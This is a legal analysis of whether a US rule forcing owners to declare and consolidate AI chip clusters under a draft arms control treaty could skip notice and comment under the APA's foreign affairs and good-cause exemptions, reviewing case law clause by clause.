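The government would have lost under either test. It claimed that a comment period would have exposed sensitive information from other countries about visa fraud, but it offered no sworn statement from an official explaining why. It had also invited comments on the rule once it was in force, which made the fear of disclosure hard to believe. A consolidation rule issued as an interim final rule would face the same problem if the agency invited comments after publication. The agency could still argue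 that waiting for comments would have been harmful, but it would struggle to argue that public discussion of the rule would be harmful.

Kelly set aside the passport rule. A year and a half later, when the plaintiffs sought legal fees from the government, the same court found the State Department's position had been reasonable because the law was so undeveloped. According to a government filing that Migala cites, the department had used the exemption for visa rules 220 times since 1946.

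The "clearly and directly involved" test is often harder to meet than the "undesirable consequences" test, but it may suit the consolidation rule better. Kelly's main example of a rule that qualifies is one that implements an agreement between the United States and another country. The D.C. Circuit has applied the exemption only to that kind of rule, in a case about Mexican truck drivers' licences. The judge reasoned that comments are unlikely to change a rule the United States has already committed to. This reasoning would fit a consolidation rule that copied the treaty's terms, but not one that added many requirements of its own.

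### The Second Circuit's two steps

In *City of New York v. Permanent Mission of India* (2010), the Second Circuit combined the tests. The State Department had exempted foreign governments' housing for their diplomatic staff from local property tax, which New York City wanted to collect. The court held that diplomatic relations and the regulation of foreign missions are "quintessential foreign affairs functions", so rules about them are exempt from notice and comment without proof of specific consequences. For subjects such as immigration, which involve international relations only indirectly, the government must still prove such consequences, as *Rajah* requires.

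The two-step approach explains most of the earlier cases, including why courts require more from immigration authorities than from diplomats. Its weakness is that the outcome depends on how a judge classifies the rule at the start. The government would describe the consolidation rule as arms control, while a chip owner would describe it as regulation of American computers inside the United States.

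The table shows where the appeals courts stand, based mainly on Migala's survey from early 2024.

| Appeals court | Approach | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| First Circuit | No ruling; a Massachusetts district court has exempted core foreign policy functions without proof of consequences | *Roe v. Mayorkas* (2023, district court) |
| Second Circuit | Two steps: core functions are exempt; other rules need undesirable consequences | *City of New York v. Permanent Mission of India* (2010) |
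| Fourth Circuit | No particular test; found the link to foreign affairs "obvious" in a case like *Yassini* | *Malek-Marzban v. INS* (1981) |
| Ninth Circuit | Undesirable consequences | *Yassini v. Crosland* (1980) |
| Tenth Circuit | Found both exemptions satisfied on much the same facts; Kelly reads the decision as using undesirable consequences | *Nademi v. INS* (1982) |
| Eleventh Circuit | Undesirable consequences | *Jean v. Nelson* (1983) |
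| D.C. Circuit | Clearly and directly involved, as most recent district court rulings apply it | *Humana* (1978), on the benefits exemption |
| Federal Circuit | Undesirable consequences | *American Association of Exporters and Importers v. United States* (1985) |
| Third, Fifth, Sixth, Seventh and Eighth Circuits | No position | None |

The split matters because a company can usually sue a federal agency either where the company is based or in Washington, so the agency would not know in advance which test it had to meet. The safest course would be to write the rule and its explanation to meet both tests, tying each provision to an article of the treaty and describing what would happen abroad if the rule were delayed.

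### Migala's two tracks and the problem of a stopping point

Migala thinks that both tests are wrong, for similar reasons. The Ninth Circuit treated "undesirable consequences" as the definition, but the Senate committee's report gave them only as an example of how a function might "so affect relations with other governments", which was the general requirement. The "clearly and directly involved" test brings back a word that Congress removed from the bill in May 1945. It is also close to circular, because a judge can't decide whether a rule clearly involves a foreign affairs function without knowing what a foreign affairs function is. Kelly criticised the undesirable consequences test for coming from a committee report, but the words "clearly and directly" come from the same report. Migala grants that Kelly, as a district judge, had to follow the D.C. Circuit's precedent.

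Migala's article also objects to how the tests have changed agency practice. The State Department used to claim the exemption in a single sentence, but agencies now write detailed justifications. They often also claim good cause for the same reasons, hoping that one argument will survive. In Migala's view, this merges two exemptions that Congress kept separate. Justifying the claim in detail can also force an agency to publish the kind of sensitive reasoning that the exemption was meant to protect.

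Migala instead proposes that courts consider a rule's subject as well as its effects. If agencies have treated the subject as a foreign affairs function for more than half a century, courts would accept the exemption without asking for proof of consequences. They would examine unusual subjects more closely, using a set of factors drawn from the APA's history and the case law.

Critics worry that this kind of reading has no limit, since almost every subject of regulation has a foreign side. Kelly's examples are a climate rule that affects other countries and a rule on domestic production of a commodity that affects trade talks. In *Permanent Mission*, the Second Circuit called the dangers of a broad reading in immigration cases "manifest", and the Eleventh Circuit had already held in *Jean v. Nelson* that a rule does not qualify merely because it touches on national sovereignty. If the subject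 alone were enough, an agency could avoid public comment by describing a rule's subject in international terms.

Migala's second track is meant to meet this objection by applying closer scrutiny to a domestic agency with a new subject. The track for established subjects is harder to defend because it relies on a long practice that few people challenged, and an agency doesn't gain a legal power by using it unopposed. But courts do treat a consistent interpretation that began when a statute was new as evidence of what the statute means, and the State Department's practice on visas goes back to 1946.

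The consolidation rule would not fit easily into either category. The Commerce Department would probably write it, regulating AI chips in domestic data centres has no history as a foreign affairs function, and the rule would affect thousands of Americans who have no dealings with foreign governments. But carrying out an arms control treaty is a much older government function. A court that looked only at the rule's subject would have to decide whether it was the chips or the treaty.

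### The State Department's 2025 determination

Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to settle the question for the whole government in the State Department's *Determination* (2025), dated 21 February and published in the Federal Register on 14 March. He declared that the APA's foreign affairs functions include the work of every federal agency in controlling who enters and leaves the country, what status those people have, and what crosses US borders, from goods and services to data and technology.

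The notice gives only a few paragraphs of reasons. Rubio based it on an executive order directing him to put core national interests first in foreign policy. *Rubio Declares Most Immigration Actions Exempt from Federal Notice-and-Comment Requirements*, by Elizabeth Jacobs (2025), quotes the notice's list of threats, which includes "dangerous drugs, weapons, and technology". The notice names "export control enforcement policies and practices" among the ways to reduce them. Rubio also wrote that the State Department "enjoys primacy among federal agencies" in conducting foreign policy, according to *Trade Regulations Exempt from Notice and Comment, State Department Declares*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

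The determination went well beyond earlier practice. The State Department had typically claimed the exemption for its own rules, as Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Declares Immigration Regulations Exempt From Public Notice* explains, although other agencies were increasingly claiming it too. When the department updated a list of exchange visitors' skills in December 2024, it justified the exemption by saying that a comment period would force it to air in public any disagreement with a foreign government unhappy with its place on the list. Rubio's notice contains no such specific reason for any particular rule.

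Kathleen Claussen and Timothy Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin’s Attempt to Redefine a ‘Foreign Affairs Function’*, argue that Congress, in the APA and later statutes, clearly did not mean to free agencies from its procedures whenever goods or people come from abroad. They object that the determination could affect rules on everything "from tomatoes to titanium to telecommunications", because nearly every agency now regulates something with an international element. They add that it covers agencies Congress deliberately kept separate from the State Department, such as the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative.

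The two professors also see a tactical purpose in claiming the exemption. To block a rule while a case is pending, a challenger must show that it is likely to win. Showing this is harder if the government can raise a plausible doubt about whether the APA's procedures apply, even if the government would eventually lose. For someone who faces deportation, a temporary order may be the only useful remedy. A chip owner would be in a similar position if the rule required it to ship its servers before the court's final decision.

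Jacobs, writing for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, is more sympathetic. She argues that the Secretary of State is the official best suited to declare what counts as a foreign affairs function, especially under a presidential order. But she does not expect courts in every circuit to accept the Secretary's determination, and she advises agencies to explain how each rule is linked to an international consequence.

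The determination changed little for chip export controls. The State Department already treated its arms export rules as exempt, and ECRA already excluded the Commerce Department's. *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) cites a former official who said the determination was unlikely to have an immediate effect on export control rules.

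The determination would not help much with a consolidation rule, because it covers transfers across US borders and not moves between buildings within the country. The agency could cite it for a companion rule that stopped owners from shipping chips abroad, but the consolidation rule would need a new determination that referred to the treaty.

### How courts have ruled since the determination

Three rulings from 2026 suggest that Rubio's determination has not made judges more willing to accept the exemption. In March, Judge Randolph Moss in Washington ruled on a regulation that would have cut the deadline for most appeals in deportation cases from 30 days to ten and made summary dismissal the normal outcome. The government argued that quick action would help it "build on momentum with international partners". Moss rejected the exemption under the "clearly and directly involved" test because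 the regulation governed proceedings inside the United States, under American law (Maddy Ligon, 2026, *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*). He added that the government would also have failed the "undesirable consequences" test, since it was accepting public comments on the regulation at the time. His discussion of the exemption did not mention the determination.

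The June ruling concerned the H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire skilled workers from abroad. In September 2025 President Trump proclaimed a $100,000 payment for new petitions, and within days several agencies put it into effect through memoranda and web pages. Twenty states sued. In *State of California et al. v. Markwayne Mullin et al* (2026), Judge Leo Sorokin of the federal district court in Massachusetts held that the payment was a tax Congress had not authorized and that the agencies should have used notice and comment.

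The government had invoked the foreign affairs exemption, but Sorokin replied that in immigration cases it applies only when the ordinary procedure would provoke definitely undesirable international consequences, and that the government had offered no evidence of any. The government also had not explained why the payment had to start immediately. Sorokin cited *Roe v. Mayorkas* for this standard. In that same decision, a Massachusetts judge had exempted core foreign policy functions without such proof, so the Massachusetts court seems to follow something like the Second Circuit's two steps.

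Sorokin's ruling does not mention the determination. The payment was a condition on the entry of people, so Rubio's wording clearly covered it. If the determination had been binding, the government would have won on this point without having to offer any evidence. The ruling shows that a judge could decide the issue without addressing the determination, but it is not a considered rejection of Rubio's position.

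The case also suggests a separate argument for avoiding APA review. The president is not an "agency" under the APA, and Sorokin accepted that officials exercising a power Congress gave to the president alone are not subject to APA review. The government lost because the judge found that Congress had given the president no power to tax. If an implementing act gave the power to order consolidation directly to the president, the government could make this argument without relying on the foreign-affairs exemption. It would still have to show that the officials were carrying out the president's order without adding duties of their own.

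In August the government won a procedural claim for a different reason. According to Legal Insurrection's *Biden Judge Blows Up Trump’s 75-Country Visa Freeze* (2026), a judge in New York held that a State Department cable freezing immigrant visas for people from 75 countries needed no public comment because it was an internal instruction to the department's employees. The consolidation rule could not qualify on that basis because it would impose duties on private owners.

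### Who decides after *Loper Bright*

A trade lawyer told Export Compliance Daily that a judge might read Rubio's notice and conclude, "It's my call." The law supports that view, because the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* (2024) on the APA itself, which directs courts to decide all relevant questions of law. Claussen and Meyer call the determination "especially poorly timed" for this reason. The State Department's claim to deference would have been weak even before 2024, because courts deferred only to an agency's reading of a statute it administered, and no single agency administers the APA.

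Under *Loper Bright*, a judge may still give weight to the executive branch's interpretation of a statute, particularly if it dates from around the time of enactment and has stayed the same since. The Attorney General's 1947 manual and the State Department's long practice on visas have some claim to that weight. Rubio's determination has very little, because it came 79 years after the APA and expanded the exemption to every agency that controls what crosses the border. A determination issued for the AI treaty would also be new, but it could be much narrower and rely on the older view that the exemption covers the foreign affairs functions of any agency.

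*Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, so the court decides what "foreign affairs function" means. Judges remain more willing to trust the executive branch on facts and on predictions about diplomacy. A judge would probably listen to the State Department about whether China would suspend its own consolidation if the United States missed day 120, as long as the department supplied evidence. The government's lawyers failed to supply it in both the passport case and the H-1B case. For the consolidation rule, they could file a sworn statement from the official who negotiated the deadline, describing what the other parties had said about delay and why the United States had agreed to 120 days.

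## Rules that carry out agreements, export controls and sanctions

The government would need less evidence about diplomatic consequences if a court accepted that the consolidation rule simply carries out a promise to other countries. Two appeals courts have exempted rules on that ground without asking what a comment period would have done to foreign relations. Those rules dealt with truck drivers' licences and radio transmitter power, but the reasoning would cover much of the consolidation rule. Agencies have also relied on the exemption for textile quotas, arms exports and sanctions, where a common concern is that people will hoard or hide things once they know a rule is coming.

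### Truck licences and radio signals

In November 1991 the United States and Mexico signed a memorandum of understanding on licences for truck drivers. From April 1992, each country would test its drivers to agreed standards and recognise the other's licences. The Federal Highway Administration implemented the agreement for the United States in July 1992 by adding a sentence to a footnote in its regulations. It did not ask for public comments or delay the effective date. The Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck drivers, challenged the rule.

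In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. Pena* (1994), the D.C. Circuit held that the rule was exempt because, at least in the part the union objected to, it "did no more than implement an agreement". The union did not claim that Mexico was violating the agreement, and if Mexico was complying, the United States would have violated its own obligations by not issuing the rule. The exemption excused the agency from both taking public comment and delaying the rule's effective date.

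This is the best precedent for the consolidation rule, but it does not establish a general exemption for rules that implement agreements. The court considered only the provision the union challenged. It also assumed that the other country was complying, so a chip owner could argue that the reasoning fails if China or another party has stopped consolidating its own chips. Finally, the licence rule removed a restriction. It exposed American drivers to more competition and, the union said, to more dangerous roads, but it did not require them to give anything up.

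Other parts of the decision help the agency. The memorandum was not a treaty, and Congress had never approved it. The highway agency could act on it because earlier statutes gave the agency power over drivers' qualifications. The exemption therefore seems to depend less on an agreement's form than on whether it creates an obligation. The highway agency had also missed the agreed date by more than three months, and the court did not hold the delay against it.

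The union also argued that comment was compulsory because the statute behind the licence rule required the agency to issue regulations "in accordance with section 553". The D.C. Circuit disagreed, reading the phrase to include the section's exceptions as well as its requirements. Congress could therefore use the same phrase in an act implementing an AI treaty without removing the foreign affairs exemption.

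The union also argued that the highway agency's own regulations required public comment and had no exception for foreign affairs. The agency won on this point only because those regulations had a good-cause clause. It had found that comments would not produce useful information, since the United States had to recognise Mexican licences even if everyone objected. The court deferred to the agency's reading of its own regulations and did not decide whether the same reasoning would satisfy the APA. The Supreme Court narrowed that form of deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). Whichever agency wrote the consolidation rule would have to check its own procedural regulations, because an exemption from the APA does not override them.

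The D.C. Circuit relied on *WBEN, Inc. v. United States* (1968), an older Second Circuit case about radio. AM signals travel much further at night because the upper atmosphere reflects them, and they can drown out distant stations. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let many stations start broadcasting before sunrise, and it found that at least half of those broadcasts violated a North American treaty that the Senate had approved in 1960. It proposed new rules in 1961, received formal comments from about 300 stations, and issued the final rules in 1967. Shortly before it finished, the United States made a supplementary agreement with Canada. Most of the final policy had gone through public comment, but two stations complained that they had no chance to comment on some terms.

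KGDN, a station in Edmonds, Washington, could broadcast before sunrise at only 58 watts, because the new agreement with Canada required that limit. Judge Henry Friendly wrote that the FCC was on "firm ground" in claiming the foreign-affairs exemption. KMMJ, a station in Nebraska, had been allowed to start when the sun rose in Atlanta, home of the main station on its frequency, which could be as early as 5.15 a.m. The new rules made it wait until 6. The FCC said the Canadian agreement required this too, but Friendly called that "dubious". The agreement relaxed the standards for broadcasts after 6 and did not expressly prohibit earlier ones. KMMJ still lost, because the FCC's original notice had been broad enough to warn it of the change.

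Friendly dealt with each station in a few sentences and did not set out a test. The remark about KMMJ was unnecessary to the result, so later courts do not have to follow it. But the Second Circuit compared individual requirements with the text of the agreement, as the words "to the extent" in section 553 seem to call for, and reached different views on two requirements in the same set of rules.

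### Textile quotas

In the 1980s the United States had agreements with many countries that limited how much clothing and fabric each could send. Officials believed that manufacturers were avoiding these quotas by shipping nearly finished clothes to a second country for light sewing or packaging, so that the clothes counted against the second country's quota. On 3 August 1984 the Customs Service published stricter interim regulations for determining which country a garment came from. They would take effect five weeks later, and the Service invited comments until October. Importers estimated that the change could cost up to $1.6 billion at retail prices.

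The trade court in New York upheld the regulations in *Mast Industries, Inc. v. Regan* (1984). It asked whether they clearly and directly involved a foreign affairs function, and held that they did to the extent that they defined or altered the limits on imports. The court rejected the government's argument that every regulation under the textile statute was exempt. It reasoned that the exemption depends on what a regulation does, not on which statute authorises it, and that the government's reading would exempt customs rules that were "entirely domestic in impact". The court also rejected the importers' narrower reading, which confined the exemption to diplomacy or to cases where public comment would clearly cause trouble abroad.

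Some of the exempt regulations closely resemble the consolidation rule. One required a formal customs entry when shipments for the same buyer arrived together and were worth more than $250 in total, so that importers could not avoid a quota by splitting a shipment. Another required documents showing where each stage of manufacture took place, which the Court of International Trade considered necessary to show compliance. By the same reasoning, a ban on splitting up chip clusters and a declaration form could be exempt along with the limit they protect, even if the treaty did not specify them.

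The court also wrote that the president performs a foreign affairs function when defining, modifying or even violating an international agreement, or when directing subordinates to do so. An agency should be careful about relying on that statement, because Customs was acting on presidential direction and the court expressly did not find that anyone had violated an agreement.

The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trade court, reached a similar result a few months later using the undesirable consequences test. In *American Association of Exporters and Importers-Textile and Apparel Group v. United States* (1985), importers complained about 75 occasions between 1980 and 1982 on which a government committee had called for talks with an exporting country or imposed quotas. They objected especially to quotas on Chinese textiles. The court held that advance notice would have had undesirable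 international consequences. American importers would have stocked up, and foreign manufacturers would have shipped as much as possible, because recent trade levels determined the size of the new quota. The president would also have lost control over when to announce a measure against another country.

The stockpiling argument applies to chips, but the government would have to add a step to it. A rush of textile imports is itself an international event, whereas an owner who used the comment period to divide a cluster among three warehouses in Ohio would be acting entirely within the United States. The government would therefore need to show that other countries would respond to the missing chips, for example by refusing to complete their own consolidation. Its case would be easier if owners were likely to ship servers abroad.

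The importers also claimed that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled them to be heard before the government imposed quotas. The Federal Circuit rejected this because the quotas limited only future purchases and took nothing the importers had already bought. The government could not use that reasoning against chip owners, because the consolidation rule would apply to hardware they already own. But since *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Constitution has not generally required a hearing before the government adopts a rule that applies to many people. Due process would therefore help an owner more in a dispute about where its own servers had to go than in a challenge to the whole rule.

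In the textile decision, the court wrote that the president's action need only be "relevant to the enforcement of some existing textile agreement". That sentence describes the president's power under the textile statute, but it is easily mistaken for a statement about the scope of the foreign affairs exemption.

In *In re Section 301 Cases* (2022), the trade court refused to extend these precedents to tariffs on Chinese goods. The US Trade Representative had asked for comments on the tariffs, and the government raised the exemption only after importers sued. In *The National Security Administrative State*, Donohue (2026) concludes that courts have narrowed the exemption and become less willing to defer to the government on matters involving national security. An agency issuing the consolidation rule should at least claim the exemption in the rule itself, so that a judge does not see the claim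 as an excuse its lawyers found later.

### Arms exports and sanctions

Two departments have regulations that classify their own work as a foreign affairs function. The State Department's regulation, 22 CFR 128.1, covers the administration of the Arms Export Control Act. The Treasury's, 31 CFR 501.804, covers rulemaking by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most US sanctions. If an agency could secure the exemption by classifying its own work, the simplest course would be to publish a similar regulation for the AI treaty.

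The State Department's regulation came up in a dispute over computer files for making guns with 3D printers. In 2018 the department proposed moving the files from its list of controlled arms to the Commerce Department's export controls, and both departments took comments. Commerce's final rule in January 2020 contained a provision on files posted online that was not in its proposal. More than 20 states sued, and the government argued that the foreign affairs exemption excused the State Department from notice and comment.

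In *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2020), Judge Richard Jones of the federal district court in Seattle rejected that argument and blocked the State Department's rule as it applied to the files. The change was part of a reform of export controls begun ten years earlier, and the government had no evidence that public comment would cause trouble abroad. Jones also did not think the standing regulation, which referred to decisions about licences and other approvals, covered removing items from the list.

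A year later, in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit vacated Jones's order. It held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing either department's rule, so it did not decide whether the exemption applied. But it noted in a footnote that the State Department had claimed the exemption for its arms list since 1954, and that Congress had ratified this position in 1976 by keeping the existing regulations in force. Migala takes the footnote as a strong hint that the court would have applied the exemption if it had decided the question.

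That seems a fair reading, but the footnote does not bind other judges, and it rests on a regulation that was already in place when Congress passed the arms export law. A new regulation for AI chips would not have that history. Congress could address this by declaring in the implementing act that regulations under it involve a foreign affairs function, but it might as well write an express exemption from section 553, which would leave less to argue about.

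OFAC states in its regulation that its rulemaking generally involves foreign affairs functions and is therefore exempt from notice, comment and a delayed effective date, but that it will accept written submissions or consult interested people informally where possible. The reason for moving quickly is much the same as with textiles. Migala explains that advance notice of sanctions could let a country or person shift or hoard assets.

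Courts have said little about the regulation itself. Sanctions cases more often concern whether OFAC was right to list someone or had the power to block particular property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), for example, the Fifth Circuit held that OFAC could not sanction certain cryptocurrency software because nobody could own or control it, so it was not property under the sanctions statute. OFAC's exemption from public comment had no bearing on that question. In *Helms v. Secretary of the Treasury* (1989), a few years before the Treasury adopted its current regulation, a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., applied the "clearly and directly involved" test, which suggests that judges decide for themselves whether the exemption applies.

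OFAC's regulation has the same weakness as Secretary Rubio's 2025 determination, because no department can settle the APA's meaning by classifying its own work. But a longer record of consistent practice supports OFAC's regulation.

Sanctions show that a rule can serve foreign policy while imposing duties on Americans at home. When OFAC blocks a foreign company's property, a bank in Ohio that holds the company's account must freeze it immediately. But the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, applies to property in which a foreign country or national has some interest, and most of the chips under the consolidation rule would have no foreign owner, customer or creditor.

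### The chemical weapons and nuclear inspection regulations

The Commerce Department's regulations for the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol are the closest in subject matter. The Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access to information and sites in the United States. Both sets of regulations require private American companies to declare certain activities and admit international inspectors. Commerce published a proposal and took comments before issuing each set.

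The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997, and the first declarations were due 30 days later. Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. Commerce proposed its regulations in July 1999 and issued them as an interim rule that December, so American chemical companies' declarations were about three years late. Commerce finished its rule for the Additional Protocol to the US nuclear safeguards agreement before the protocol entered into force in January 2009. It published the proposal on 25 July 2008 and the final rule 98 days later, on 31 October.

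Since Commerce had consulted the public, it did not need an exemption from prior comment for the main part of either set of regulations. An agency may ask for comments without admitting that it has to, so these precedents don't prove that declarations and inspections at private sites are ordinary domestic regulation, though a challenger to the consolidation rule would say they do. As the Ninth Circuit noted, the State Department asked for comments on its proposed gun rule in 2018 while stating that the exemption applied. But the precedents make it hard to argue that agencies have always treated arms control rules for private industry as exempt, which is the kind of long practice that would count in a rule's favor under Migala's theory.

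The United States missed the chemical treaty's first declaration deadline by years and the treaty survived, so a judge might ask why a month's delay over AI chips would do more harm. The government could answer that chemical companies were not going to hide their plants during the delay, and that the parties to a chip treaty might be giving up hardware on the understanding that their rivals were doing so at the same time. It would need evidence from the negotiations to support this. The nuclear case suggests that the government can often avoid the problem by finishing the regulations before it brings the agreement into force.

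Agencies have claimed the exemption for some other treaty-related rules that restrict Americans. Migala cites the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's yearly adjustments to Pacific halibut fishing and a Drug Enforcement Administration order that implemented an international drug convention by restricting isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid. These examples show only what agencies believe they may do, since they are not court rulings. They are still useful because in both, an international body changes a limit from time to time, as the AI treaty's governing body could.

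### Applying the exemption to each clause

An agency could follow Friendly's approach and compare each clause of the consolidation rule with the treaty. If the treaty requires the clause, *Pena* supports an exemption. If the treaty doesn't address it, the agency could ask whether the United States could keep its promise without such a clause. *Mast* supports an exemption for provisions needed to make a limit work, although an appeals court might not extend the exemption to them. The table applies this approach to the website version of the draft treaty.

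| Clause of the consolidation rule | What the draft treaty decides | Likely result | Closest authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of more than 16 H100s | The exact threshold | Exempt | *WBEN*, on the 58-watt limit |
| Contents of the declaration | The list of details for the register | Exempt | *Mast*, on proof of origin |
| Declaration within 30 days | Only that the government's register is due by day 120 | Some deadline is probably exempt; the choice of 30 days is open to challenge | *Mast* and *WBEN* |
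| Consolidation by day 120 | The duty and the date | Exempt | *Pena* |
| Ban on splitting or hiding clusters | The duty to find and consolidate every cluster | Exempt | *Mast*, on split shipments |
| Advance notice of transfers | 14 days' notice to the treaty body | Exempt for the time needed to give that notice | *Pena* |
| Choice of receiving facilities | Only that the government must declare them | Doubtful | *WBEN*, on the 6 a.m. start |
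| Exceptions and extra time for particular owners | No exceptions above the threshold | Doubtful | *WBEN*, on the 6 a.m. start |
| Appeals | Nothing | Not exempt as foreign affairs | Judge Moss's 2026 ruling on deportation appeals |
| Payment for moving or lost use | Nothing | Not exempt as foreign affairs | None close |

The choice of facilities would probably cause the most trouble. Suppose the agency required every small cluster on the East Coast to move into one company's data centre in Virginia. That decision would determine who paid for transport, who collected the rent and how far a laboratory's staff had to travel when a server failed. Foreign governments would care that inspectors could monitor the building, but they would have little reason to prefer Virginia to New Jersey. Public comments could change the outcome of such a decision. The government would have a stronger case under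 MIRI's fuller 2025 text, which requires the treaty body to approve each transfer in advance, because that body would then have a say in where the chips went.

The agency can defend the 30-day deadline more easily if it explains how it calculated it. The register is due on day 120, chips need time to travel, and the treaty body must receive 14 days' notice of each transfer. If these steps take 90 days, owners have to declare by day 30. Without such an explanation, the deadline looks more like the 6 a.m. start, which was consistent with the agreement with Canada but not clearly required by it.

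The draft treaty has no exception for, say, a hospital that needs two more months because its servers run a diagnostic system. If the agency granted one, it would be departing from the treaty and could hardly claim to be only carrying it out. *Mast* might protect a departure that the president had ordered, but probably not one that an agency had chosen on its own. The agency still has a reason to offer waivers. The Second Circuit let the FCC change the terms for whole classes of stations without a hearing for each one, partly because a station with unusual circumstances could ask for a waiver.

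Rules on appeals and payments may qualify for other exemptions. Section 553(b) does not require comment on rules of agency procedure, so the agency could publish at least the procedure for appeals immediately, provided it did not alter owners' underlying rights. The exemption for grants, benefits and contracts could cover a programme to pay for transport. The limits of both exemptions are disputed.

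These differences are a reason to issue two documents. The first would contain the threshold, the declarations, the duty to consolidate and the ban on evasion, all tied to articles of the treaty, and would take effect at once under the foreign affairs exemption. The second would propose the list of facilities, the exceptions and the payments, with a short comment period while owners prepared their declarations. But owners cannot ship their servers until they know where to send them. If the comment period would leave too little time for the moves, the agency would need another ground, most likely good cause, for issuing the list of facilities without comment.

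### American-owned chips in American buildings

A chip owner would object that the whole rule is domestic, whatever the treaty contains. It would control what an Ohio company does with computers it bought lawfully, keeps in Ohio and uses to serve American customers. No goods or people would cross a border. The trade court in *Mast* was unwilling to exempt regulations with an entirely domestic impact, and forcing owners to move their chips would affect people at home far more than a new customs form would. The owner could also argue that if an agreement with another country is enough to exempt a rule, a president could avoid public comment on pollution or working hours by signing an agreement on the subject first.

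The best reply is the 58-watt limit on KGDN, an American station that used its own transmitter on American soil to reach American listeners. The exemption still applied because the limit came from an agreement with Canada. On this view, the exemption applies because the government is keeping a promise to another country. Governments usually keep arms control promises by restricting their own forces and companies at home, so an exemption limited to conduct abroad would exclude most arms control. It is reasonable to worry that presidents would sign agreements to avoid comment, but the exemption would cover only the terms the other country had obtained, and the agency would still need a statute authorising the rule.

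The owner could argue that the radio case is different because KGDN's signal could interfere with Canadian stations, while a server in Ohio does not interfere with anything in China. The government would answer that the D.C. Circuit described both the licence rule and the radio rule as solving "a problem requiring coordination", and that physical interference was only one example of such a problem. Each party to the AI treaty would agree to restrict its chips because the others were restricting theirs. A judge could accept this argument without accepting MIRI's view of how dangerous advanced AI is.

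The government's reply seems stronger for the clauses that repeat the treaty, at least in Washington and New York, whose appeals courts decided *Pena* and *WBEN*. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and its many AI companies, the government would still have to produce evidence of undesirable consequences. The owner has the better argument everywhere for clauses the agency devised itself, because no foreign government bargained for them.

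### Non-binding agreements and stricter rules

The answer changes if the United States makes only a political commitment, such as a joint statement by leaders. *Pena* depended on the fact that the United States would have broken an international obligation without the rule, and a non-binding statement creates no legal obligation. If the statement is also vague, a judge would have no terms to compare with the regulation. The agreement on military AI that the US government says President Trump and President Xi reached in November 2026, for instance, is too general for an agency to copy into a rule.

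The government could still win even if the agreement were not binding. *Mast* exempted some import limits that the United States had imposed by itself, and the undesirable consequences test does not depend on whether an agreement is binding. If China had promised to consolidate its chips on the same day as the United States, a delay could do serious diplomatic damage even though neither promise was enforceable. But the agency would have to prove that damage, whereas under a binding treaty it could rely mainly on the text. A statute and an international trade arrangement also supported the textile limits. If the implementing act applied only once a treaty entered into force, a joint statement would give the agency no power to issue the rule.

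An agency might instead want to go beyond a binding treaty, for example by lowering the threshold from 16 H100s to eight because small clusters are hard to find. A ban on splitting a group of 24 chips into three groups of eight would protect the treaty's limit, but a rule covering someone who had never owned more than nine chips would create a new limit that the agency could not say other countries had required. The exemption would probably still cover the treaty's threshold, but the owner of nine chips would have a good claim to notice and comment.

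The answer would be different again if the treaty body itself lowered the threshold, because an American rule that copied a binding change would be carrying out an obligation, much like the yearly halibut adjustments. Owners might still argue that the treaty body had exceeded its powers. In *Hopson v. Kreps* (1980), Alaska Native whalers challenged regulations that the Commerce Department adopted after the International Whaling Commission ended their exemption for subsistence hunting. They claimed that the commission had no jurisdiction to end it. The district court dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, so the international body's decision did not by itself keep the whalers out of court.

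The FCC's 1967 radio rules allowed it to suspend or modify a station's permission to broadcast before sunrise, without prior notice, when necessary to carry out an agreement with a foreign government. The consolidation rule could contain a similar clause for changes to the threshold. Owners would then know from the start that the threshold might fall at short notice, and the agency would not need to write a new rule for a change that might last only 30 days.

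## Showing good cause

The agency would need good cause for any clause of the consolidation rule that the foreign affairs exemption does not cover, such as the choice of receiving facilities. It would probably claim good cause for the whole rule as well, in case a court rejected the exemption. The claim depends on what would happen during a comment period, so the agency would have to collect its evidence before it published the rule.

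### The three grounds

An agency needs only one of the three statutory grounds: that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". According to the committee report that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the procedure is impracticable if it would unavoidably prevent an agency from carrying out its functions on time. The public interest ground applies when the procedure itself would do harm. In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Brown (2012) gave the example of a proposal whose announcement would allow the financial manipulation that the agency wanted to stop.

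Agencies often claim both the impracticability and public interest grounds on the same facts, and courts rarely separate them, but the two require different evidence. The treaty deadline and the danger from unmonitored chips are reasons to act quickly, so they support the impracticability ground. The risk that owners would hide their chips after reading a proposal supports the public interest ground, and it would remain even if the agency had plenty of time.

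Comment is "unnecessary" only for routine, insignificant rules that matter little to industry or the public. An order to relocate privately owned servers would not qualify, though the agency might use this ground for a few details it had no power to change. In *Metzenbaum v. FERC* (1982), the D.C. Circuit called comment on a non-discretionary action a "futile gesture". If the implementing act required the agency to adopt the treaty's threshold of 16, comment on that number would be equally futile. Comment would still be useful on questions the act left open, such as how to count chips that an owner had networked across two buildings.

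President Trump tried to expand the use of good cause in a memorandum of 9 April 2025, which directed agency heads to invoke the exception when they repealed regulations they considered unlawful. Agencies have also claimed good cause for repeals that the president specifically ordered, such as the Energy Department's repeal of its definition of a showerhead that month. The Congressional Research Service cites *Consumer Energy Council of America v. FERC* (1982) as an obstacle to the memorandum's general policy, because the D.C. Circuit held there that whether a regulation is defective is itself a question that warrants public comment. An agency can more safely skip comment when a court has already struck down the regulation for procedural reasons, as the same court held in *Friends of Animals v. Bernhardt* (2020).

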